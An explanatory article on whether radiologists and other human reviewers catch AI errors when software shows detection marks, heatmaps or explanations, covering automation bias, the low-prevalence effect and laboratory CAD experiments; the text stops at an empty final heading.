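# Do people catch AI errors when they are shown explanation overlays?

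## What is an explanation overlay, and what counts as catching an error?

An explanation overlay is anything an AI system places on or beside the material under review to show what it found or why, such as a box on an X-ray, a wash of colour over a photograph, a shaded clause in a contract or a short paragraph of reasons. The overseer is the person who reviews the system's output and can overrule it. The usual argument for overlays is that they help overseers notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested this in clinics, laboratories and online experiments, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they did not all measure the same thing.

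Breast screening is the standard example. A radiologist opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, on which software has already outlined a small patch of tissue and put the number 74 beside it. Transpara is one such product. Its manufacturer describes a score from 1 to 100 for each suspicious region and a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, in the clearance summary for version 2.1.0 published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024). The radiologist may consult these scores before, during or after her own reading. The summary also warns that the software does not replace her own review, so she has to check its output as well as use it.

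*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three roles for mammography software: it can replace one of two human readers, sort examinations by risk, or assist a radiologist while she decides. Overlays matter most when the software assists a radiologist.

### Marks and explanations

The box, circle or outline is a detection mark. Radiologists have worked with such marks since 1998, when computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms came into use. A mark often comes with a score, and scores that look alike can mean different things. ProFound Detection, which the FDA (2024) also cleared, labels each mark with a percentage, the algorithm's confidence that the finding is cancer, and the physician confirms or dismisses it. Transpara's examination score is closer to a ranking. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*,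 Transpara's makers calibrated version 1.7.0 so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall into each score from 1 to 10. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, at least 90 of the roughly 100 women who score 10 do not have it.

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured layer over the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Highlighted text marks the equivalent parts of a document. Written explanations have become common with language models. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, radiology residents saw a sentence of "AI interpretation" next to a numerical risk.

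A mark shows where the model found something suspicious, while an explanation should also give the grounds for that verdict. An overseer can check a mark by examining the tissue inside it. To check an explanation, she has to judge whether the grounds support the verdict and whether the model relied on them, and she cannot determine the second by inspecting the image or the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician would expect, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's actual computation. A heatmap can highlight the right lesion and still be unfaithful.

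An overlay's name is a poor guide to what an overseer can learn from it, because products and papers often blur the line between detection marks and explanations. The software in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* produces a "heatmap" that colours suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100, so it is a coloured detection mark. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* treats the display of suspicious regions as an element of explainability, although a region shows the radiologist where the suspected problem is, not why the software flagged it. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists with heatmaps that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, so the heatmaps did not reflect any model's computation.

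### The AI miss and the false mark

An overseer has to catch both AI misses, where the system fails to report a real finding (false negatives), and false marks, where it reports a finding that is not there (false positives). *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that a false positive burdens the woman screened and uses up the clinic's resources, while a false negative may delay a diagnosis.

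False marks are much easier for a radiologist to notice than AI misses. A false mark gives her a place to inspect and a claim to reject. When the AI misses diseased tissue, the overlay shows no outline or score for her to question, just as it would if the tissue were healthy. To catch the miss, she has to search the unmarked parts of the image as though the software were not there.

Display settings can hide regions that the software scored as somewhat suspicious. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports that version 1.5.0 of Transpara marked a region only if its score exceeded a threshold, by default 60, so a region that scored 58 was left unmarked, just like one that scored 3. Other products explicitly report that they found nothing. The output categories of the system in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification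 and Diagnostic Confidence* include "no findings", so the system can give that label to a case in which it missed an abnormality. This may be the worst arrangement, because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians defer most to a machine when it advises that a case is normal.

A false mark and a miss can also occur together. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, four radiologists reviewed 120 interval cancers (cancers that come to light between screening rounds) to which an AI system had given its highest risk score. The system had located 93 of them correctly. In the other 27, it had given a high score to a woman who did have cancer but had not located the cancer correctly. A radiologist who inspects a misplaced mark, finds healthy tissue and moves on has caught the false mark but not the system's failure to mark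 the cancer.

A person could not have caught every AI miss. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had received low-risk AI scores. Radiologists who reviewed the screening images judged 12 of those 19 to be true negatives, meaning that no cancer was visible at the time. A fair test of whether people catch AI errors has to exclude such cases.

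### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical screening round of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. The radiologist calls back 48 women for further tests, and 8 of the 48 have cancer.

- Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that she finds: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy women whom she correctly leaves alone: 950 of 990, or 96%.
- The recall rate is the share of all women whom she calls back: 48 of 1,000, or 4.8%.
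- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 8 of 48, or about 17%.

The first reader in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* had a specificity of 97.6% and a sensitivity of 68.6%. The AI system had a sensitivity of 68.3% when its threshold was set to the same specificity.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that contain the thing searched for. Without access to earlier images, ProFound Detection had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 59% on a test set in which 26% of cases were cancers. Researchers call such a set enriched because it has far more cancers than radiologists see in ordinary work. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in the invented round, the software would flag 9 women with cancer and about 410 without. The radiologist would then get nearly all their practice at overruling the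 software from false marks rather than misses.

Raising the threshold for suspicion also increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. At a specificity of 70%, Transpara found 97.4% of the cancers in its two-dimensional test mammograms; at 97%, it found 80.8%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5, while Transpara's 0.960 means that it would rank about 96 of 100 such pairs correctly.

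Psychologists often prefer d′ ("d-prime"), which separates how well a person tells two things apart from how readily she says yes. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after converting each into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For the radiologist above, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.04), or 0.84 + 1.75, which is about 2.6. Suppose she becomes more willing to recall women, and now finds 9 of the 10 cancers but calls back 95 healthy women instead of 40. Her sensitivity has risen, but her d′ is still about 2.6 because she is no better at telling which women have cancer. Her greater willingness to recall is measured separately, by the criterion *c*. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, report both measures, along with recall rate and positive predictive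 value. They worked in the laboratory partly because misses are hard to count in a clinic, where radiologists do not know which cancers they have missed.

Applied to a radiologist's decisions, none of these measures takes account of whether the AI was right.

### Catch rate, overreliance and automation bias

The catch rate is the share of the cases the AI gets wrong in which the overseer still reaches the right decision. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call the same quantity the "error recovery rate".

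Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, overreliance and the catch rate add up to 100%. With more options, they may not, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Automation bias can produce overreliance, in which people follow a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine missed it, and commission errors, where they act on wrong advice. In radiology, these correspond to trusting an AI miss and trusting a false mark. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission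 errors using software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software wrongly gave no alert than when they had no software.

The comparison with unaided work matters because a person who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that researchers define overreliance differently. One common definition counts every final agreement with wrong advice, while another counts only cases in which the person began with the right answer and gave it up. The second definition requires recording the person's answer before they see the advice. Most of the experiments in their review did this, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that such an answer is seldom available in ordinary work.

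### Higher accuracy with fewer catches

The average quality of people's decisions and the number of AI errors they catch can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, an AI system is right on 90 of 100 cases and wrong on 10. The same person works through all 100 cases twice, once unaided and once with the overlay.

| Correct decisions | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
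|---|---|---|---|
| Person unaided | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person with overlay | 88 | 3 | 91 |
| Copying the AI every time | 90 | 0 | 90 |

With the overlay, the person's accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, but her catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. She now accepts seven AI errors, at least five of them on cases she got right alone. Her accuracy is only one point higher than that of someone who copies every AI answer.

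Overall accuracy equals the AI's accuracy times the rate at which people are right when it is right, plus the AI's error rate times the catch rate. When the AI errs on a tenth of cases, the catch rate has only a tenth of the weight, so even a fall to zero would lower overall accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. The gain from the overlay is real, and a patient would be right to want it, but it depends on the AI's accuracy staying high. If that accuracy dropped to 60%, say because a clinic bought a new scanner, and the person's behavior didn't change, she would be right on about 71% of cases with the overlay and 80% without it. The overlay improves her accuracy only when the AI is right on more than about 74% of cases.

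Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that, in decisions with two options, a person's accuracy can rise just because she follows the AI more often. Suppose an AI is 70% accurate and a person cannot tell its good advice from its bad. If she follows 70% of its recommendations at random, she can expect to be right 58% of the time. If she follows all of them, she will be right 70% of the time, a gain of 12 points with no improvement in her judgement. People can also reach the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. Over ten decisions in which the AI makes three errors, a person who follows every recommendation scores 70% and catches none of the errors. Someone who catches all three but also overrules three correct recommendations scores 70% too.

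An overlay can raise both the catch rate and agreement with correct answers. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Adding written explanations from a language model raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. The catch rate rose from 27.5% to 47.5%, so people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

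Published studies differ in whether they report how people did when the AI was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, and the reviewers had already excluded many studies with no measure of the second kind. An earlier Transpara clearance, which Innolitics summarises, rested on a study in which the average AUC of 14 radiologists rose from 0.866 to 0.886 with the software. That average does not show how they did on the examinations that the software misjudged. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both overall reliance and responses to wrong advice. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations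 and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A reader who saw only the overall gain might conclude that explanations had helped people catch errors, so readers of any overlay trial need to know which of the two figures it measured.

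## Why do trained readers miss visible abnormalities even without a machine?

Radiologists were missing visible cancers long before software marked any of them, and the causes of those misses remain when a person has an AI system to check. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites estimates that radiologists miss 20 to 30% of cancers in breast screening. Some of these cancers are ambiguous or barely visible, but in many cases a radiologist who knows about the cancer can see it in the images from the previous screening round. Much of what psychologists know about such misses comes from recording where people look.

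### Tracking a reader's gaze

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films the reflection from the cornea. The reflection's position relative to the pupil shows where on the screen the person is looking. The eye rests on one spot, then jumps to another. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) defines a fixation as a rest of roughly a tenth of a second or longer. Dwell time is the total time a person spends looking at one region.

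People see fine detail only near the point where their eyes are fixed. The useful field of view is the area around that point in which they can pick up what the task requires, and it is wider for a large bright mass than for a faint speck. Coverage is the share of the image that has fallen inside this area during a search. Researchers calculate it by assuming a radius for the area, and too large a radius makes the search look more thorough than it was. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites an estimate that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before concluding that it contains no lesion.

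In the late 1970s Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used gaze records to sort radiologists' misses into three kinds. The radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as looked at if the radiologist's gaze paused within 2.8 degrees of it, which is about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

| Kind of miss | Gaze pattern | Share of misses |
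|---|---|---|
| Search | No fixation near the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Gaze near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Gaze near the nodule for more than 600 milliseconds | About 45% |

In a recognition failure, the radiologist looks at the nodule but does not separate it from the background. In a decision failure, she looks long enough to have noticed something, then judges it harmless or normal. The 600-millisecond boundary is rough, because a long look does not prove that she consciously considered the nodule.

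Later estimates of the search failures are similar. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports that radiologists never fixate on about a third of the nodules they miss in lung screening, and that the figure for mammography is 24 to 36%. Radiologists therefore do look at most of the abnormalities they miss, and telling them to look everywhere would not help with those.

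Kundel and Nodine later revised the idea that search always comes before recognition. Expert radiologists often detect a cancer from their first overall impression of a mammogram, before scanning it, and then move their eyes to check. Novices are more easily distracted. In one experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, novice pathologists returned to conspicuous but irrelevant regions nearly three times as often as experts.

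People can also miss targets when the image is not difficult. People searching for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of Ts in plain view. Wolfe and Choi (2025) cite evidence in *Error-prone states in visual search* that these errors are largely random, since someone who has missed the T in a display is about as likely as before to miss it when shown the same display again.

### The low-prevalence effect

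People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with baggage X-rays, driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

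Evans and colleagues tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss cancers because they are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names to a hospital's routine screening. Fifty showed a visible cancer, and 50 came from women who had stayed cancer-free for at least two years. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported spotting a planted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours.

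The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. The 15 cancers that their practice had missed were visible, since at least one of the six readers in the session found each of them, and seven were found by all six. False positives were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Prevalence was not the only difference, since the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation for the extra misses. The pooled error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the experiment. If the radiologists had only been more reluctant to say "cancer" in the clinic, d′ would have been the same in both, so the setting may also have contributed,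 though it is hard to be sure with only 50 cancers. The mammograms also came with CAD overlays, so the 30% is not strictly a miss rate for unaided reading.

Other experiments seem to contradict the effect. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in radiologists' AUC. But AUC would stay the same if readers only adopted a stricter threshold, even though they would miss more abnormalities. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, consistent with a change in threshold. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the effect, because neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare. Errors were few overall, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

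*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 1 to 30% and one of 40 to 60%. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

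The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn not to expect a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted their criterion to prevalence only when they received feedback. Radiologists rarely learn immediately whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the shift that occurs in clinics.

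Few experiments have tested a prevalence below 1%, but some data come from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out in it that any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. A good AI system's errors are also rare targets for the person overseeing it, and any one kind of error is rarer still.

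### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

A person who expects to find nothing might stop searching sooner, or might want stronger evidence before saying that a target is present. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) calls the first change a lower quitting threshold and the second a stricter decision criterion.

If a reader stops searching early, the additional misses should be targets she never looked at, and her "absent" answers should come faster. She should also raise fewer false alarms because she inspects fewer objects that could fool her. If she instead demands more evidence before reporting a target, she should miss targets she did look at, and false alarms should fall because she dismisses lookalikes too. Both explanations predict more misses and fewer false alarms, so researchers need response times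 or gaze records to tell them apart.

Wolfe and Van Wert found signs of both in a simulated baggage search. Over 1,000 trials, they raised and lowered the share of bags that contained a target in a smooth wave. The searchers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with this share, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. When 98% of bags contained a target, false alarms rose and the rare "absent" answers became very slow.

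Gaze records support the idea that readers stop searching early when abnormalities are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people fixate fewer objects per display as prevalence falls. Expectation alone can also shorten a search. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues. In each, 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after being given different figures for the number of abnormal images. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. The extra time may not have made them more accurate. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, note that earlier eye-tracking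 studies of chest X-rays found longer scrutiny at higher expected prevalence but no difference in accuracy. Even the lowest expected prevalence in Reed's experiments, 30%, is far above the prevalence in screening.

Slowing people down does not remove the effect either. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. They took longer but were no more accurate. Peltier and Becker suggest that the volunteers may have made up their minds and then waited before pressing the key.

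A newer explanation is that readers get bored and their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 60 people searched for a coloured T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. On a quarter of the trials, the experimenters asked afterwards whether the participant had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses prevalence explained little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. The researchers conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too, which is a weaker claim than the title's. The differences between the competing statistical models were often small, and a long series of letter displays may be duller than a radiologist's list.

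### Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness

Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to report another in the same image. Researchers named this satisfaction of search because they assumed that the radiologist, satisfied with her first finding, stopped looking. According to Brunyé and colleagues, Berbaum and colleagues later found that people who detected one lung nodule on a chest X-ray could still detect others, but their willingness to report them changed. Another proposal is that keeping track of earlier finds uses up working memory. Searchers do keep looking back at what they have already found, although nobody had tested this idea on medical images when Brunyé and colleagues wrote. Whatever the cause, a conspicuous finding can make a subtler one easier to miss, and a machine's mark might have the same effect.

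What a radiologist is looking for also affects what she notices. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Inattentional blindness is a more extreme failure, in which people miss a fully visible but unexpected object because they are focused on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty did not see it. Most of those 20 had looked straight at it, so a map of their gaze would have shown that region as covered.

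Hults and colleagues reserve "inattentional blindness" for failures to notice objects that are entirely unexpected and that people can ignore while still doing their assigned task. A gorilla in a lung scan fits this definition, but cancer in a mammogram does not, because radiologists know that some mammograms will contain it. They reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine and concluded that most did not clearly show it to be the cause of the errors. A missed tumour, for instance, may be a rare target that the radiologist was looking for. The distinction may matter for prevention. Tests of attention and memory help predict who will do well at deliberate search, so an employer could select for that ability, but they hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected.

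### Showing searchers where they have looked

People are bad at remembering where they have looked. In one experiment that Drew and Williams cite, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. Showing readers the regions they had not examined therefore seemed an obvious way to prevent search failures, and two laboratories independently tried it.

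Drew and Williams ran six experiments with 109 people, most of whom searched outdoor photographs for a faint shape. In some experiments, people could press a key to see a red tint over the areas they had not looked at, or over those they had. In another, a grey mask hid each region until they looked at it. None of this reliably improved accuracy. Accuracy appeared to improve only when people gave an answer, saw the ten regions they had viewed least, and could then change their answer. But the highlighted regions included the target on only about 8% of the trials that had one, and people did no better on those trials than on the rest. The benefit also disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, and they concluded that it was probably a fluke.

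Peltier and Becker tested 369 students. Targets appeared in 10% of the displays. In crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, a grey veil that lifted from each region as the student looked at it raised the hit rate, minus false alarms, from 50% to 64%. A veil that covered each region after the student looked at it lowered the same measure from 57% to 43%. Uncovering the picture automatically, one region at a time, also made performance worse. Neither gaze-driven veil helped students find a T among Ls.

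Peltier and Becker suspect that the veil discouraged students from returning to regions they had only partly examined. Return visits did drop, from 30% to 13%. A student may glance at a crowded region, see several figures and still miss Waldo, yet the display would mark the whole region as searched. Neither laboratory tested radiologists, who might use such a display better. Even so, the display could directly help radiologists only with abnormalities they had not looked at, which are about a third of those they miss.

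## What do machine marks do to visual search in the laboratory?

Drew and Williams, and Peltier and Becker, tested gaze displays that showed people where they had already looked. A detection mark shows people where to look next, which ought to be more useful. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test this because the experimenter decides which targets to mark and so knows about every miss. In most of these experiments, the researchers use no detection software but draw the marks themselves and deliberately put some in the wrong place.

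### Letters hidden in noise

*When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports two experiments with 47 people who had no medical training. They searched for a target letter among other letters, all embedded in cloudy visual noise, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Some saw marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the other letters, and the rest saw no marks.

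In the first experiment, the letters were hard to see. People who saw the marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. People without marks found 81%. An unmarked target is an AI miss, so the marks lowered the catch rate for misses by 25 percentage points.

People with marks spent more of their search time on the marked areas and examined less of the rest, as AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* describes. Their total search time was no shorter, so a clinic that monitored only reading times would have noticed nothing wrong.

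In the second experiment, the letters were easy to see but hard to identify, and the marks helped people judge which letter was the target rather than find it. The marks did not significantly harm performance on unmarked targets, and did not improve it either, probably because people no longer needed help finding letters. In the first experiment, someone who skipped a region had almost no chance of seeing a faint letter there. In the second, the unmarked letters stood out from the background, so people still noticed them and could inspect them. In Kundel and Nodine's terms, the marks caused search failures in the first experiment, but such failures were unlikely in the second.

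In the second experiment too, people who had the marks examined a smaller part of the display, but their performance did not suffer much. Each experiment had only about two dozen people, though, so a modest drop could have gone undetected. Medical images probably fall somewhere between the two experiments, because radiologists miss both abnormalities they never looked at and ones they did.

### How a gain on average hides the loss

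If the display software in the first experiment marks 75 of 100 targets, people find about 73 of the 75 marked targets and 14 of the 25 unmarked ones.

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56% ≈ 87%

People found 87% of targets with the marks and 81% without them, so a trial that reported only overall sensitivity would make the software look like a success. But the software missed 25 targets, and people would have found about 20 of those without marks. With marks, they missed about 6 of those 20, while finding about 12 other targets they would otherwise have missed.

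The marks also change which targets people miss. With the marks, people miss about 13 of the 100 targets, and the software missed 11 of those too. If people had searched without marks and someone had then added the software's finds to theirs, the combined list would have missed only about 5 targets, although it would also have included every false mark. Much of the value of a second check comes from making different mistakes from the first, and showing people the marks while they searched removed part of that value.

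Drew told AuntMinnie that the benefit for marked targets was "roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets", leaving no net benefit. On hit rates alone, the first experiment did show a net benefit. The loss on each unmarked target was larger than the gain on each marked one, but marked targets were three times as common. Drew may have had both experiments in mind, since the second found no benefit.

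### How good does the software have to be?

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many targets software must mark before its marks help at all. If *m* is the share of targets it marks, people with marks find 97*m* + 56(1 − *m*) per cent of all targets. The marks break even when this equals the 81% that people find unaided:

97*m* + 56(1 − *m*) = 81

41*m* = 25

*m* = 25/41 ≈ 61%

Software that marked half of the targets would lower overall sensitivity to about 77%, while software that marked 90% would raise it to about 93%. The break-even share, at which marks leave overall sensitivity unchanged, is the unaided hit rate minus the hit rate on unmarked targets, divided by the difference between the hit rates on marked and unmarked targets.

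The calculation's most important assumption is that people would find 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones however good the software was. In practice, their reliance on the software would probably change with its quality. If people trusted better software more and found only 30% of the targets it left unmarked, the break-even share would rise to 76%, or to 84% if they stopped looking for unmarked targets altogether. Reliance can also fall, for example when people receive a strong warning that the software makes mistakes. Poor software may therefore do less damage than the formula predicts, as long as people know it is poor.

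The formula also assumes that unmarked targets are no harder to find than marked ones. An experimenter can arrange this, but a manufacturer can't, because real software tends to miss faint abnormalities, which people also miss more often. The formula ignores the extra false marks that come with a lower threshold.

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid's reliability was below about 70%. This threshold is similar to the previous one, but reliability and the share of targets marked are different measures, so neither threshold confirms the other.

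### Rare cancers in real mammograms

Half of the displays in the 2012 experiments contained a target, but cancers are rare in screening, so Kunar and colleagues tested what marks do when targets are rare. Each of their five experiments had 24 participants, mostly in their early twenties. The researchers pasted tumours into real mammograms of healthy breasts, always where a person looking at the tumour would recognise it. Participants could correct accidental responses, so the figures below exclude mistakes they noticed at once.

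In the first experiment, participants searched unmarked images for one particular cancer. They missed 0.7% of cancers when half of the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% of images did, again showing the low-prevalence effect.

The second experiment added a red box as the software's mark. In the low-prevalence condition, each participant judged 5,000 images over five sessions, and 100 of the images contained the cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, lay elsewhere in the breast in 20, and was absent in 20. Participants knew that the box could be in the wrong place or missing. They missed 5.6% of the cancers inside a box, 14.8% of those outside one, and 25.8% of those in images with no box.

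Weighted by how often each case occurred, these figures average 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.2% that people missed without software, so the marks did not reduce misses overall. By the break-even formula, the simulated software needed to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly to break even, but it marked only 60%.

The comparison is imperfect because it is between different groups of people. Those who had marks also worked through five times as many low-prevalence images, and some of their extra misses may have come from boredom. The difference between 25.8% and 10.2% was statistically significant, but the difference between 14.8% and 10.2% is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

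People may have done worst when there was no box partly because of the low-prevalence effect, not just overreliance on the software. Kunar and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but the composition of the images suggests it. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 (6.4%) contained a cancer. Of the 3,750 without one, only 20 (about 0.5%) did, making cancers about four times rarer there than in the full set of 5,000. Participants also dismissed healthy images faster when there was no box (in 669 milliseconds against 748).

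If so, better software would make the problem worse. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and the software marks 95 of the cancers and a tenth of the healthy women. That leaves 5 cancers among 8,915 unmarked examinations, so a radiologist would have to search about 1,800 examinations with full attention for each missed cancer she could catch. This is another reason to doubt that reliance stays fixed as software improves.

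### A harder search, and more false alarms

Radiologists do not know in advance what a cancer will look like, so in the last three experiments participants searched for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, and then said which kind they had found. Marks appeared in the fourth and fifth experiments but not in the third. The table gives the share of cancers that participants missed. The last column weights the three kinds of case by how often they occurred.

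| Search task | No software | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box | All cancers, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| One known cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Any of eight masses, in 50% of images | 8.5% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| Any of eight masses, in 4% of images | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

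In the first three rows, the software barely changed the overall miss rate, but fewer of the missed cancers were inside a box and more were ones the software had not marked correctly.

In the last row, the share of missed cancers fell by half, but participants also became much more willing to report a mass. Without software, they reported a mass in 13% of the healthy images. With it, they reported one in 47% of the healthy images with a false box and 32% of those with no box, or about 36% overall. The pooled rates for all masses give a d′ of about 2.2 without software and 1.7 with it, so there is no sign that the boxes made people better at telling masses from healthy tissue.

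The boxes may not have caused all of those false alarms. False alarms were similarly frequent in the fourth experiment's high-prevalence condition. When a new group did only that condition in the fifth experiment, they reported a mass in only 11% of healthy images with a false box and 7% of those without one. The earlier group may have been unusual, or the long sessions may have affected them. In both experiments, though, people raised more false alarms when a false box was present, so they trusted the machine when it marked a healthy image as well as when it missed a mass.

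The boxes also seemed to affect how people classified what they had found. In the fourth experiment, participants called a cancer cancerous 72% of the time when it was inside the box, 74% when there was no box and 60% when the box was elsewhere. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed any mass outside the box was benign.

A simpler explanation may account for part of this. Participants never had to say where the mass was. Someone who mistook the healthy tissue inside a misplaced box for a mass would have pressed "present", and that answer would have counted as finding the cancer elsewhere in the image. If people mistook the tissue in a false box for a mass as often in these images as in healthy ones, they found about 54% of the cancers outside the box in the low-prevalence condition, rather than the recorded 76%. The same correction gives 77% for people without software and 76% for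 images with no box.

That would make misplaced boxes much more harmful than the table suggests. It would also mean that missing boxes did no harm in this condition, although they did the most harm in the second experiment. False alarms were rare in the second experiment, so the correction would barely change its results. Whether missing or misplaced marks do more harm seems to depend on the task.

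### Marks that appear only on request

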